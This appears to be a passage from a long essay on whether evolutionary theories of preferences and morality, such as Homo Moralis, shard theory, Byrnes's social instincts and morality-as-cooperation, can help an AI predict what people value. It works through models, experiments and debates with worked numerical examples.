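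The prediction about neighbours' past income is a more useful test, because earlier theories did not include it. Rayo and Becker support it only indirectly. They assume that a general rise in income doesn't make people less happy, so the weights in the reference point can't add up to more than 1. If a person's own past income has a weight of 0.5 and their neighbours' present income a weight of 0.9, the weight on the neighbours' past income has to be −0.4 or lower. This is a reasonable argument, but a direct test would be to follow people whose neighbours had become richer and check whether the effect on their happiness faded.

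If the model is right, felt happiness is a poor measure of what people value. Someone who has got used to a better-paid job may feel no happier, but she would still refuse to go back to her old salary. An AI that maximised her happiness could do so by lowering her expectations or impoverishing her neighbours. The model also complicates Sotala's suggestion that feelings encode a value function. When people in the model choose as well as they can, their happiness varies from day to day only with luck, so it is closer to a measure of surprise than of value.

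### A utility function with a moral term

The second result concerns how people treat each other. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, consider a large population in which people meet in pairs, act on their preferences, and have more or less reproductive success depending on the outcome. They conclude that selection favours this utility function:

*u*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − *k*)π(*x*, *y*) + *k*π(*x*, *x*)

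Here *x* is what the person does, *y* is what the other person does, and π(*x*, *y*) is the person's own payoff. The last term, π(*x*, *x*), is the payoff they would get if the other person did the same. The number *k*, between 0 and 1, is their degree of morality. Someone with *k* = 0 is purely selfish, while someone with *k* = 1 does whatever would be best if everyone did it, which resembles a principle in Immanuel Kant's ethics.

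The prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. Each of two people can cooperate or defect, and the table gives the first person's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A selfish person defects in either case, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. For someone with a degree of morality *k*:

- If the other person cooperates, cooperating is worth 3(1 − *k*) + 3*k* = 3, and defecting is worth 5(1 − *k*) + 1*k* = 5 − 4*k*. Cooperating is at least as good if *k* is 1/2 or more.
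- If the other person defects, cooperating is worth 0(1 − *k*) + 3*k* = 3*k*, and defecting is worth 1. Cooperating is at least as good if *k* is 1/3 or more.

Oddly, a player needs less morality to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, because defecting earns 2 more than cooperating when the other player cooperates but only 1 more when the other player defects. The moral term favours cooperation equally in both cases.

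When two people each have a *k* between 1/3 and 1/2, each would rather defect if both are cooperating and cooperate if both are defecting. They can resolve this by choosing at random with suitable probabilities. Alger and Weibull work through the same game with 2 added to every payoff. In their general solution, people with the same *k* never cooperate if *k* is 1/4 or less and always cooperate if it is 2/3 or more. Between those values, they cooperate with probability (4*k* − 1)/(1 + *k*), which is 2/3 when *k* = 1/2.

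### Why selection might favour it

The result depends on an index that Alger and Weibull call σ, the probability that someone of a rare new type meets another person of that type. For siblings, σ is 1/2, the same as their relatedness in Hamilton's rule.

Suppose almost everyone does *x* and a rare type does *y*. The rare type's average payoff is (1 − σ)π(*y*, *x*) + σπ(*y*, *y*), which is the utility function above with *k* = σ. So if the existing population has *k* = σ, its members already do whatever would give a newcomer the highest payoff, and a newcomer can at best equal their payoff.

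In the prisoner's dilemma, siblings who always defect earn 1. Rare cooperators earn 0 half the time and 3 the other half, an average of 1.5, so they spread. A population that always cooperates isn't stable either, because its members earn 3 while a rare type that cooperates at random half the time averages 3.125. The stable behaviour is to cooperate two-thirds of the time, which earns everyone about 2.56. Selection therefore favours some morality here, but not enough to produce the best outcome for everyone.

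Unrelated people may also meet others like themselves more often than they would by chance. Alger and Weibull imagine business students in classes of 100. A teacher changes the ethics of 40 students in one class on average, and half of all graduates go into business with a classmate. The index is then 39/99 × 1/2, or about 0.2, which is too low for any cooperation in the example above.

In Alger and Weibull's model, the same person may be quite moral towards her family and selfish in a large anonymous market. In a version where people can recognise each other's group, morality is positive within groups but zero between them. Alger and Weibull mention language, ethnicity, nationality and religion as possible applications. A single value of *k* would therefore be a poor description of anyone, even if the theory were correct.

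### Morality or altruism?

An altruist cares about the other person's actual payoff, whereas Alger and Weibull's moral person cares about what would happen if both acted alike. Imagine two drivers arriving at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. If both go or both wait, neither gets across and each earns 0. If only one goes, that driver earns 2 and the one who waits earns 1. In a country where everyone always goes, a selfish visitor would wait, and so would an altruist. A fully moral visitor (*k* = 1) would toss a coin, because neither driver would get across if both always went or both always waited. The locals would be better off meeting the selfish visitor, who always lets them go first.

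Alger and Weibull say their theorem shows which kind of preference evolution favours. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, argue that it doesn't show that morality beats altruism. They mainly object to its definition of stability, which requires the existing type to do better than newcomers in every equilibrium, meaning every combination of choices that nobody wants to change. If there is no equilibrium, the existing type meets this requirement automatically.

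Letting people choose at random can repair this in two ways. Under the first, moral people sometimes behave differently from altruists, but altruists can then invade and win. Under the second, nobody can invade, but every equilibrium between moral people is also an equilibrium between altruists. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two altruists who give the other's payoff half the weight of their own also have an equilibrium in which they cooperate two-thirds of the time. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* concludes more generally that if any preference is stable once people can randomise, it leads to the same behaviour as altruism with a weight of σ.

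This is a serious objection to the claim that selection favours the moral formula in particular. It does not undermine the more general conclusion that people should care about more than their own payoff when they tend to interact with others like themselves.

### Estimates of *k*

In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (2024), van Leeuwen and Alger tested the formula in a laboratory. According to a 2021 draft, 136 people at Tilburg University in the Netherlands played 18 games for money. Some were prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player saw the first player's move. In others, players decided whether to trust someone with money, or whether to accept an unequal split. All participants chose what to do in both roles and estimated what others would do.

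Researchers need the estimates of others' behaviour to separate morality from altruism. An altruist's choice depends on what she expects the other player to do, while a moral person's choice depends partly on what she would do herself in the other role.

The researchers estimated *k* for each participant, along with attitudes to having less or more than the other player. Excluding 27 people with extreme estimates, the median *k* was 0.18 and the average was 0.24. When the published study fitted a single set of preferences to everyone, the estimate was 0.10. These values are too low to produce cooperation in the earlier example, though individuals varied a lot. Including *k* helped predict choices that the researchers had not used to fit the model, about as much as established motives like altruism and inequality aversion do.

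Participants often cooperated only if the other player had done so. On average, 31% cooperated after the other player cooperated, and 6% after the other player defected. The formula can explain this, because two people who both plan to cooperate first and then copy the other's move will always cooperate with each other. In the imagined world where everyone follows this plan, nobody defects, so planning to punish defection doesn't lower their payoffs.

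These results are encouraging for the formula as a description of behaviour, but they provide little evidence about its evolutionary origin. The theory predicts that *k* equals σ. The researchers matched participants at random, so σ was zero in the laboratory, and any morality participants showed must have come from elsewhere. It could be left over from a past in which similar people tended to interact, but nobody knows σ for our ancestors, so almost any estimate of *k* would be compatible with the theory. Upbringing could also produce the same results, for example if parents ask their children "What if everyone did that?" Alger and Weibull's model allows children to acquire values from their parents through culture as well as genes.

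### Training an AI to use the formula

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to give this utility function to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. Before training, GPT-4o cooperated as first player in 97% of sequential prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 30% for people. But it did so almost regardless of the payoffs, and its estimated *k* was 0.05. After the researchers trained it on 400 worked examples of the game, solved for someone with *k* = 0.5, its estimated *k* rose to 0.41. The method worked less well for selfishness, as a version trained on examples with *k* = 0 had an estimated *k* of 0.17.

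The moral version did not always follow the formula in other games. In one, a player could offer a split of 85 points to 15, and if the other player refused, both got 10. The moral version refused this split 98% of the time. The formula never recommends refusing, because accepting gives the responder more, and both players would also earn more on average if both accepted.

In a test of pricing by two rival firms, the moral version of GPT-4o charged less than the normal competitive price when the instructions emphasised competition. But a firm that considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price should charge more than a selfish firm, since both firms profit from high prices. GPT-4o may have learned something closer to an everyday idea of being good than to the utility function. Customers might welcome the lower prices, but the result undermines the hope that training on a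 formula makes an AI's preferences precise.

Evolution plays almost no role in this work. Lu and colleagues chose *k* = 0.5 to give self-interest and morality equal weight, far above the 0.10 estimated for people. They used the formula to define a target they had chosen, so the target would be no better or worse if the formula had no evolutionary basis.

### A simulated society

Language models can also be used to simulate our ancestors. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, put eight agents, mostly run by GPT-5-mini, in a simulated hunter-gatherer society. The agents could gather plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and reproduce. Prompts assigned two agents to each of four moral types. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who cared about others in return, kin-focused agents about their families, and selfish agents only about themselves.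 Children inherited their parents' type. The table shows the number of runs in which each type had surviving members after 80 steps.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that selection favours cooperation. They also suggest that universal morality does well when it is hard to judge others, because universal agents don't waste time deciding whom to help and rarely make a bad impression. Simpler models can't easily represent this hypothesis, since their agents don't form opinions of each other.

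The evidence for this explanation is weak. Universal agents survived in all four runs with hidden types but in only half of the eight standard runs. If hiding types made no difference, there would still be about a one in seven chance of universal agents surviving in all four hidden runs. When agents had less time to communicate, reciprocal agents survived more often than universal ones, although Zhou and colleagues count this setting in favour of their explanation.

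Selfish agents fail partly because they are defined as having children but not looking after them, and newborns start with so little health that they usually need food from their parents. Real selfish people could still look after their children. The agents' reasoning also comes from a model trained on human writing, which includes many stories and theories about the benefits of cooperation, so the simulation may partly reproduce what people believe about morality rather than how it evolved.

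### From "could have evolved" to "did evolve"

A mathematical proof shows that selection would favour a preference if certain conditions held. Rayo and Becker assume that selection can produce the best happiness function within the brain's limits, and that people still have the adaptations it produced in the ancestral environment. Alger and Weibull assume that people can't observe each other's preferences. If they can, people may treat someone differently because they know that person is altruistic or spiteful, and selection can favour very different preferences. Alger and Weibull's proof that all other behaviour is unstable also assumes that for every possible strategy there could be a type of person who always follows it. Real mutations may never have produced some of these types.

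Different assumptions can also lead to the same preference. Rayo and Becker mention a model by Larry Samuelson in which people compare themselves with others because copying other people's consumption is useful when they don't know how much to consume. A man's envy of his neighbour's new car fits both explanations. But on Rayo and Becker's account, the envy should fade if the neighbour stays rich, while on Samuelson's it should presumably be strongest when the neighbour is likely to know something useful.

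If a formula predicts well, an AI could use it whichever explanation is right, as with the survey results on jealousy. For example, to predict whether a woman will help pay for a shared garden, the AI could estimate *k* from her other choices and check whether the moral formula predicts her behaviour better than a model based on altruism.

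## Can genes specify values, or only the rewards from which values are learned?

A formula like Alger and Weibull's describes which preferences selection would favour, but genes still have to build a brain that has those preferences. Genes guide the brain's growth before a child knows what other people are, let alone what would happen if everyone acted as she does. Sibling detection raises the same difficulty, since the child's brain has to register that her own mother is caring for a particular baby. Some alignment researchers think this difficulty is too severe for selection to have given people most of their values directly.

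### Finding a concept that nobody has learned yet

The best-known version of this argument comes from Alex Turner, who developed shard theory with Quintin Pope. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) begins with programmers who want to build an AI that values trees. The AI will form a concept of trees during training, so the programmers might hope to write some code that checks how many trees the AI believes there are and rewards it accordingly. But they would have to write this code before training, when they can't know which parts of the network will end up representing trees. Turner thinks genes have the same problem with the brain:

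1. People learn concepts such as death and status during their lives, probably in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.
2. The connections in the cortex probably start out random, so the place where a concept will end up isn't predictable. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person.
3. To make people fear death directly, genes would need to build a circuit that becomes active when a person thinks about death.
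4. Such a circuit would have to connect to the cells that represent death, and genes can't specify which cells those will be.
5. So genes can't directly make people fear death, or care about most other abstract things.

Suppose Nadia, a junior surgeon, wants her consultant to think well of her. If Turner is right, her genes don't specify a circuit that recognises the consultant's good opinion, because she had to learn what consultants and opinions are. Turner's examples of thoughts that genetically specified circuits can't detect include thinking about one's family, thinking about cheating on a partner, and believing that someone else has higher status.

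The nerve cells that carry signals from the eye grow in predictable places, so genes can specify circuits that use those signals. For example, they could build a circuit that triggers a reward in response to the look of a cute face. Genes also shape the adult brain indirectly, much as programmers shape a neural network by choosing its training method and data. But programmers who have made those choices still can't predict where the network will represent trees.

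Perhaps genes can locate concepts because they form in predictable places relative to each other, with edges in one area, shapes in the next and people further along. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. A circuit that detected the concept of a person by its usual location would miss it in them, so it can't explain why they care about others. This is a good reply, but Turner accepts that genes might detect a concept in some way that doesn't depend on its location.

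He concludes that at least one of these must be true:

- The problem is solvable for AI, and genes have solved it.
- Genes have solved it in a way that AI designers can't copy.
- Genes can't directly reach the vast majority of interesting thoughts and concepts.

Turner favours the last, but his confidence has varied. In July 2022 he put the chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people at under 4%. After talking to the researcher Richard Ngo, he gave an 8% chance that genes can reach several interesting kinds of thought. He lowered this to 3% in August, partly because of a 1950s criticism of calling behaviour innate. For example, the pecking of chicks looks instinctive but develops from movements they make inside the egg. In October 2024 he raised his estimate to 30% because of gradient routing, a way of training neural networks so that they learn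 particular things in chosen parts of the network. Brains might do something similar, although Turner says this isn't clear.

The point about chicks seems a poor reason to lower the estimate, since genes could have arranged the movements inside the egg. The later revision is more telling, because if one new training method can make the conclusion ten times more likely to be false, the argument depends heavily on which mechanisms people have thought of so far.

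### Is this a blank slate?

Shard theory, which traces values to past rewards, builds on this argument. It holds that genes supply only fairly crude reward circuits and a general ability to learn. Nadia, for example, might have found smiles and hugs rewarding when she was small. She would have learned that pleasing adults led to them, and her habit of seeking approval would have spread to teachers and then to her consultant.

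On this account, selection favoured the rewards and the learning, and most human values are by-products. For this reason, one of the theory's developers expected to find most evolutionary psychology implausible, but admitted having read little of it.

Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology, replied in October 2022 that shard theory was a relatively "blank slate" view, one that attributes too much of the mind to experience. He thinks Turner misunderstands how adaptations evolve. A genetic variant produces a slightly different brain and spreads if that brain works better, he says, so genes don't need to locate anything in the brain. Miller adds that Turner's argument would also imply that genes can't build hearts, retinas or antibodies.

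This reply mostly misses the point, because Pope and Turner agree that successful variants spread. They ask what kind of circuit a variant could build if the circuit has to respond to a concept whose location in the brain differs between people. Hearts and retinas don't raise this problem, because they grow in the same place in everyone. Antibodies are closer to Turner's picture, since genes build the general immune system that Buller described rather than specifying each antibody.

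Miller's better argument is that biologists since Darwin have learned a great deal about animal behaviour by asking what problem it solved, usually without knowing how genes build the relevant circuits. In Tinbergen's terms, shard theory is mainly about how values develop in an individual, while Miller asks about their adaptive significance. Someone following his approach would ask what Nadia's ancestors gained from a good reputation and then predict whose opinion should matter most to her and when. Those predictions could be right even if every step in the development of her values involved learning.

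He also points out that genes can rely on regular features of the environment. Lungs need oxygen to grow properly, but it would be odd to say that they learn their structure from the air. Similarly, genes needn't contain everything a child knows about space and time, because every child will encounter solid objects that fall. If every child also encounters people who can help or harm her, genes may reliably produce a concern for reputation without containing a concept of reputation.

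### What heritability shows

Most of Miller's case rests on behaviour genetics, which studies how far genetic differences account for differences between individuals. He says that researchers have found mild to moderate heritability for many traits related to values, including political, religious and moral ones, and gives these broader figures:

| Evidence | Heritability |
|---|---|
| 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and over 14 million twin pairs | 0.49 on average |
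| 2015 meta-analysis of 134 studies of personality | About 0.40 |
| 2014 review of research on intelligence | About 0.20 in infancy, 0.80 in adulthood |
| 2019 meta-analysis of animal behaviour, covering 476 estimates | 0.24 on average |

The first figure covers traits that include metabolism and heart function, so it isn't specific to values. But it would be surprising if values were a complete exception.

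Heritability is the variation due to genetic differences divided by the total variation in a population. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest version:

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

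Suppose religiosity correlates at 0.50 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins. Its heritability is then 2 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.50. Genes explain all the similarity between identical twins, so growing up in the same home adds nothing. The other half of the variation comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including measurement error. Miller reports that the shared family environment typically has negligible effects.

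A heritability of 0.50 means that genetic differences account for half of the variation in religiosity within a particular population, not that genes determine half of a person's religiosity. The figure can change when the environment does. Suppose that genetic differences contribute 4 units of variation, differences in schooling 4 and everything else 2. Heritability is 4/10, or 0.40. If every child then goes to the same kind of school, the variation from schooling disappears and heritability rises to 4/6, or 0.67, although nobody's genes have changed.

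Heritability also doesn't measure whether a trait is innate. Genes build hands with five fingers, but the heritability of finger number is low if most people with fewer lost them in accidents. If all parents loved their children to the same degree, there would be no variation for genes to explain, even if natural selection had produced that love. A trait can also be heritable without being an adaptation. Miller himself co-wrote a 2012 study on the heritability of talking and texting on smartphones, which are too recent for texting to be an adaptation. Any genetic influence on texting must work through a more general trait, such as how much a person enjoys company.

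Pope was surprised that Miller saw shard theory as a blank-slate theory. He had roughly guessed that genes explain about half the variation in values. He thinks reward circuits differ between people, just as they must have differed between foxes for breeders to domesticate them. These differences could produce different values even if people learn all their values. Shard theory therefore rules out extreme genetic determinism but doesn't predict any particular heritability.

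Miller also argued that if shard theory were true, genes would matter mostly before birth, so heritability would fall as people gain experience. For many traits it rises instead. Pope replied that the reward system affects people throughout their lives. A newly created reinforcement learning agent acts at random, and its behaviour reflects its reward function only after training. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work on the brain influenced Turner's argument, gave the example of a girl whose reward function disposes her towards authoritarian ideas. She won't be an authoritarian child if she hasn't heard any, but by adulthood she will probably have come across some and found that they appeal to her.

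So the twin studies are strong evidence against the idea that upbringing and culture explain all differences in values, but they give little reason to favor either Miller or Pope, since both expect values to be heritable. Brain scans showing that genes influence the whole cortex also give little reason to favor either side, because Pope and Byrnes accept such an influence. The designer of an image-recognition network similarly decides how its layers connect, but the network still has to learn what cats look like.

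Pope infers from the size of the human genome, about 3 billion base pairs, that most of the brain's contents must be learned. At 2 bits per pair, the genome holds about 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so even 1 bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, almost 17,000 times as much. But as a commenter pointed out, a short program can generate a large and elaborate structure. So although genes can't list every connection separately, they may still have the capacity for a status detector, which would presumably need only a tiny fraction of 750 megabytes.

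### Intricate rewards and far more complicated desires

Byrnes takes a position between Miller's and shard theory's. He divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a steering part, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering part contains circuits that genes specify in detail, and it supplies the rewards. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes this as a learner with a teacher inside the same brain. The steering part's signals are more varied and elaborate than the reward functions of today's AI systems, and they differ from species to species.

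Shard theory's developers called the innate reward circuits crude, a word Byrnes says he wouldn't have used. He guesses that describing them fully would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. He likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and thousands of other things, and there obviously isn't a separate gene for each. Genes affect his sense of taste and perhaps his sense of beauty, and his other influences come from experience. For example, he would probably like the river a bit more if he had had his first kiss beside it.

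Part of the dispute is over what "values" means. Pope and Turner use the word for what Byrnes would call desires, such as a liking for a particular river, which is clearly learned. Miller usually means broader tendencies, like how much someone values safety or new experiences, and these are much closer to the rewards themselves.

Byrnes agrees with Turner that genes can't wire a circuit to the particular cells that represent death, and he doubts that people have an innate fear of death at all. But he thinks genes can reach some learned concepts indirectly. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022) proposed reverse-engineering the innate reactions behind human social behaviour, and gave examples of how they might work. The difficulty is that the cortex stores what it learns without labels that the steering part could read. If a colleague tells Nadia that the consultant admires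 her, she feels a thrill that she wouldn't feel if the colleague had named someone else. Something in the brainstem has to respond differently to the two sentences, even though they are almost identical.

### How Nadia could come to want approval

Byrnes proposed a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024), which he has since turned into a 26-page paper (2026). Applied to Nadia, it works like this:

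1. Innate circuits in her brainstem respond to rough signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or eye contact. They switch on a signal that means "thinking of another human".
2. Other parts of her brain learn which thoughts tend to accompany this signal. Eventually the thought of the consultant can switch it on when he isn't there.
3. The signal briefly draws her attention away from the state of her own body. Any idea of a feeling that is active in her cortex at that moment is therefore likely to concern him.
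4. From her own experience, her brain has already learned to link the idea of pleasure to actual pleasure. When she sees that the consultant is pleased, the same link becomes active.
5. Her steering system now has two pieces of information, that she is thinking of another person and that the idea of pleasure is active. Together they indicate that someone else is pleased, and the system can respond with a reward.

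Byrnes suggests that the link in the fourth step adjusts only while Nadia is paying attention to her own body. If it also adjusted while she thought about other people, it would soon weaken, because she would often think of pleasure without feeling any.

The reward also depends on whether she regards the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on how much the encounter matters to her, which shows in her level of physical arousal. A simple version would be:

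reward = importance × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose that Nadia's friendliness towards both the consultant and her neighbour is 0.5, but that importance is 0.8 for the consultant and 0.2 for the neighbour. If each is pleased by 1 unit, she gets a reward of 0.4 from the consultant's pleasure and 0.1 from the neighbour's. If she comes to see the consultant as an enemy, with a friendliness of −0.5, his pleasure gives her −0.4, and she will enjoy seeing him fail. (The numbers are invented, and Byrnes doesn't think the real interaction is simply a multiplication.)

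So far this explains why she wants the consultant to be happy, but not why she wants him to be happy with her. Byrnes's answer is that the circuit responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact or calls her name, and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about her. She gets the largest rewards when people are pleased while thinking of her, so she learns to seek exactly that. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) accordingly splits the output of this one circuit into four kinds of reward:

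| How she sees the other person | Other person's feelings in general | Other person's feelings about her |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward | Approval reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward | Provocation reward |

This account is much more specific than Sotala's, and it has testable consequences. If it is right, people who barely react to a distant voice but react strongly to eye contact would care more about being admired than about others' welfare. Byrnes expects this of extraverts and thrill-seekers, though he hadn't checked and calls the prediction weak. He also thinks people crave approval from those who can affect their lives, even those they don't admire. His nine-year-old son constantly tried to impress his parents but hardly cared about the opinion of a four-year-old who idolised him.

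Direct evidence is scarce. In one experiment, rats freed trapped companions only if they were on friendly terms with them, but Byrnes accepts that rats might simply find the sound of a contented rat rewarding. Nobody has identified the cells that carry the "thinking of another human" signal, though Byrnes suggests looking for them by tracing the connections out of the brain's innate face detector. He is very confident about the division between learning and steering and about the first two steps, and fairly confident about the general mechanism in the rest. He is much less confident about the particular circuits for compassion and approval, which he calls oversimplified at best.

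A commenter also pointed out that wanting approval explains why Nadia follows her profession's norms, but not why anyone began punishing people who break them. People wouldn't punish to win approval unless they already expected punishment to win it. Byrnes answered that people first get angry when others make their lives worse. Others then learn to read such anger as a sign of what a person cares about, so condemning a cheat becomes a way to be known as honest. This is plausible, but it would make much of morality depend on social learning as well as on the reward.

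### Does the desire for status refute Turner?

Eli Tyre thinks the desire for status shows that evolution can make people pursue an abstract concept. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, he observes that people plan for decades to gain prestige by whatever standard their culture uses, from military success to citation counts, and seek it even on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. He contrasts this with male sexual preferences. Men don't find a woman less attractive when they learn she is infertile, which suggests that selection made them like visible signs of fertility rather than fertility itself, but no set of visible signs would cover all the forms that status takes.

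If Tyre is right, Turner was wrong to include status among the things that genes can't detect, or at least to think that it matters much. Byrnes replied that the approval reward begins with face-to-face encounters and spreads to similar situations, such as online conversations. The trick works because the idea of being happy is much the same for oneself as for someone else. It couldn't make people want inclusive fitness, which has no such connection to anything they feel.

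Another commenter suspected that the success was partly an illusion, because people may use the word "status" for whatever humans turned out to want. Learning that grooming is a mark of status in some primates didn't make the commenter want to be groomed.

The objection is reasonable, because nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether it is exactly what people seek. But even a rough match would mean that genes can steer people towards something quite abstract without detecting it directly. Turner's argument would then be right about how genes wire the brain, but would have less bearing on what people end up valuing.

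### Concepts that form around bodily signals

Jan Kulveit, who co-founded a research group on systems made up of humans and AIs (AXRP, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, 2024), disputes that genes must search for finished concepts. Long before the cortex evolved, organisms were finding food and avoiding danger, so they already had circuits that regulated hunger, fear and reproduction. Part of the cortex's task was to predict signals from the body, including the effects of these older circuits, so learned concepts are connected to the circuits from the start. Kulveit notes that merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the body's fear response.

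Nadia's idea of the consultant's disapproval would form together with a racing heart and a hot face. No mechanism would have to locate the idea afterwards, because she learned it partly by predicting those sensations.

Turner agreed that he should have discussed this possibility, but asked for evidence that it gives genes meaningful access to abstract concepts. The example of the armed stranger shows that a thought can set off a bodily reaction, but a person could have learned this connection from frightening films. Kulveit's account also needs to explain why disapproval makes Nadia's heart race. Byrnes offers an explanation based on eye contact, which an innate circuit can detect, so the two proposals may work best together. Kulveit is unsure whether such influence counts as direct or indirect.

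### What a model-builder can take from function

A model-builder can use evolutionary explanations before this dispute is settled. On Turner's, Byrnes's and Kulveit's accounts, evolutionary function is a better guide to people's rewards and learning biases than to their finished values. Suppose the approval reward evolved because it kept our ancestors on good terms with useful allies. An AI would then have some reason to expect Nadia to care about the opinion of people who can affect her future. To predict whether she will come to value honesty, surgical skill or expensive clothes, it would also need to know whose approval she has wanted and what those people admired. Byrnes observes that thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, so two children with the same rewards could acquire very different values from different neighbours.

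Even a complete record of a person's rewards might not be enough to determine what they value. *Locating values in the space of possibilities* argues that people's values depend partly on how they divide up possible situations, and that this division has several independent sources. Praise after a successful operation may teach Nadia to value being the best if she thinks of her operations as tests of her ability, or to value her patients' recovery if she thinks of them as help for patients. This argument is hard to reconcile with Sotala's view that people's concepts derive largely from their rewards.

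Miller's point about regular environments suggests that evolutionary function should predict values more directly when nearly everyone has the experiences that shape them. Nearly all parents see their baby's face, hear it cry and hold it, so attachment to one's baby can develop reliably even if much of it is learned. Function should be least useful for predicting values that depend on lessons only some people receive, such as a surgeon's views on professional etiquette.

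The findings on heritability are useful in a different way. If religiosity correlates at 0.50 between identical twins, and Nadia's identical twin is two standard deviations more religious than average, the best first guess is that Nadia is one standard deviation above average. The AI could make this guess without knowing whether religious belief has any evolutionary function.

It also matters whether an AI tries to satisfy a person's rewards or the values she has learned from them. Byrnes mentions that people might become addicted to flattering digital friends, which could provide the approval reward without any human approval. Nadia has learned to want the good opinion of a particular surgeon who has watched her operate, and she may not regard a chatbot's praise as a substitute. An AI whose model of her contained only her rewards might treat that praise as giving her what she wants.

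## Do evolutionary theories of morality predict what people value?

Nadia's values depend on whose approval she wants and what those people admire. What people admire varies from place to place, but some conduct, such as courage and loyalty to one's family, seems to win admiration almost everywhere. Two evolutionary theories of morality try to predict which kinds of conduct are admired this widely, so they are easier to test than Sotala's definition.

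### Seven problems of cooperation

According to the theory of morality-as-cooperation, morality is a collection of solutions to problems that arise when people could gain by working together or by avoiding a fight. Some of the solutions are biological and others cultural. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, take seven problems from evolutionary biology and game theory and derive a kind of morality from each:

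| Problem | Solution | What people should judge good |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives carry copies of one's genes | Help them when the benefit to the genes outweighs the cost | Caring for family |
| People gain by acting together, but only if their choices match | Follow leaders, traditions or signs of membership | Loyalty to the group |
| Someone can accept a favour and give nothing back | Cooperate with those who cooperate | Returning favours, taking revenge, making amends |
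| Rivals want the same thing, and a fight would hurt both | The stronger displays strength | Bravery |
| The same | The weaker gives way | Respect for superiors |
| Rivals want something they can divide | Split it | Fairness |
| Rivals want something one of them already has | Leave it with the holder | Respect for property |

The theory predicts that people in every society will judge all seven kinds of behaviour morally good, except when the behaviour gets in the way of some larger form of cooperation, as loyalty among bank robbers does.

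The last row shows how the game theory works. Suppose two people want a fruit tree worth 4, and the loser of a fight ends up 10 worse off. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets (4 − 10)/2 = −3 on average. If both back down, they share the tree and get 2 each. Now suppose everyone follows the rule "fight if you got there first, otherwise back down", and each person arrives first half the time. Nobody fights, and each person gets 4 when first and nothing when second, an average of 2. Among these people, someone who always fights gets 4 when first and an average of −3 when second, which averages 0.5 overall. Someone who always backs down gets 2 when first and nothing when second, an average of 1. Both do worse than the people who follow the rule, so the rule is stable.

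However, the opposite rule, that the latecomer gets the tree, is just as stable in this game, since it also settles every dispute without a fight. The game explains why people would want a convention, but it needs a further assumption to explain why the convention favours owners, such as that owners fight harder for what they have. Curry and colleagues point out that many animals respect prior possession, which makes the prediction more plausible, but that evidence comes from observing animals rather than from the game.

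### The test in 60 societies

Curry and colleagues tested their prediction on ethnographies, which are anthropologists' accounts of particular societies. They used 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive that holds at least 1,200 pages on each. The archive's compilers had chosen these 60 to represent all the major regions of the world.

A search for material on ethics and norms found 3,460 paragraphs. Two of the researchers read them all and noted whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed. They identified 962 moral judgements in 761 paragraphs.

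| Behaviour | Judged good | Judged bad | Societies where it was judged good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping the group | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 |

The only exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as approving of respect for property.

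These results are hard to reconcile with the view that moral codes vary without limit. But a score of 961 to 1 makes the evidence for this particular theory look stronger than it is. The instructions allowed coders to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and few people would have expected any society to think it wrong to help one's brother. Most rival theories also predict these results, so, as with the survey results on jealousy, they do little to favour any one theory.

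The evidence on fairness is thin. If a quarter of all societies disapproved of dividing disputed resources, nine societies chosen at random would still all approve about one time in thirteen. The coders' initial agreement on fairness was also only 0.14, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, because the third coder had included sharing in general, while the first two wanted to count only cases where sharing had settled or prevented a dispute.

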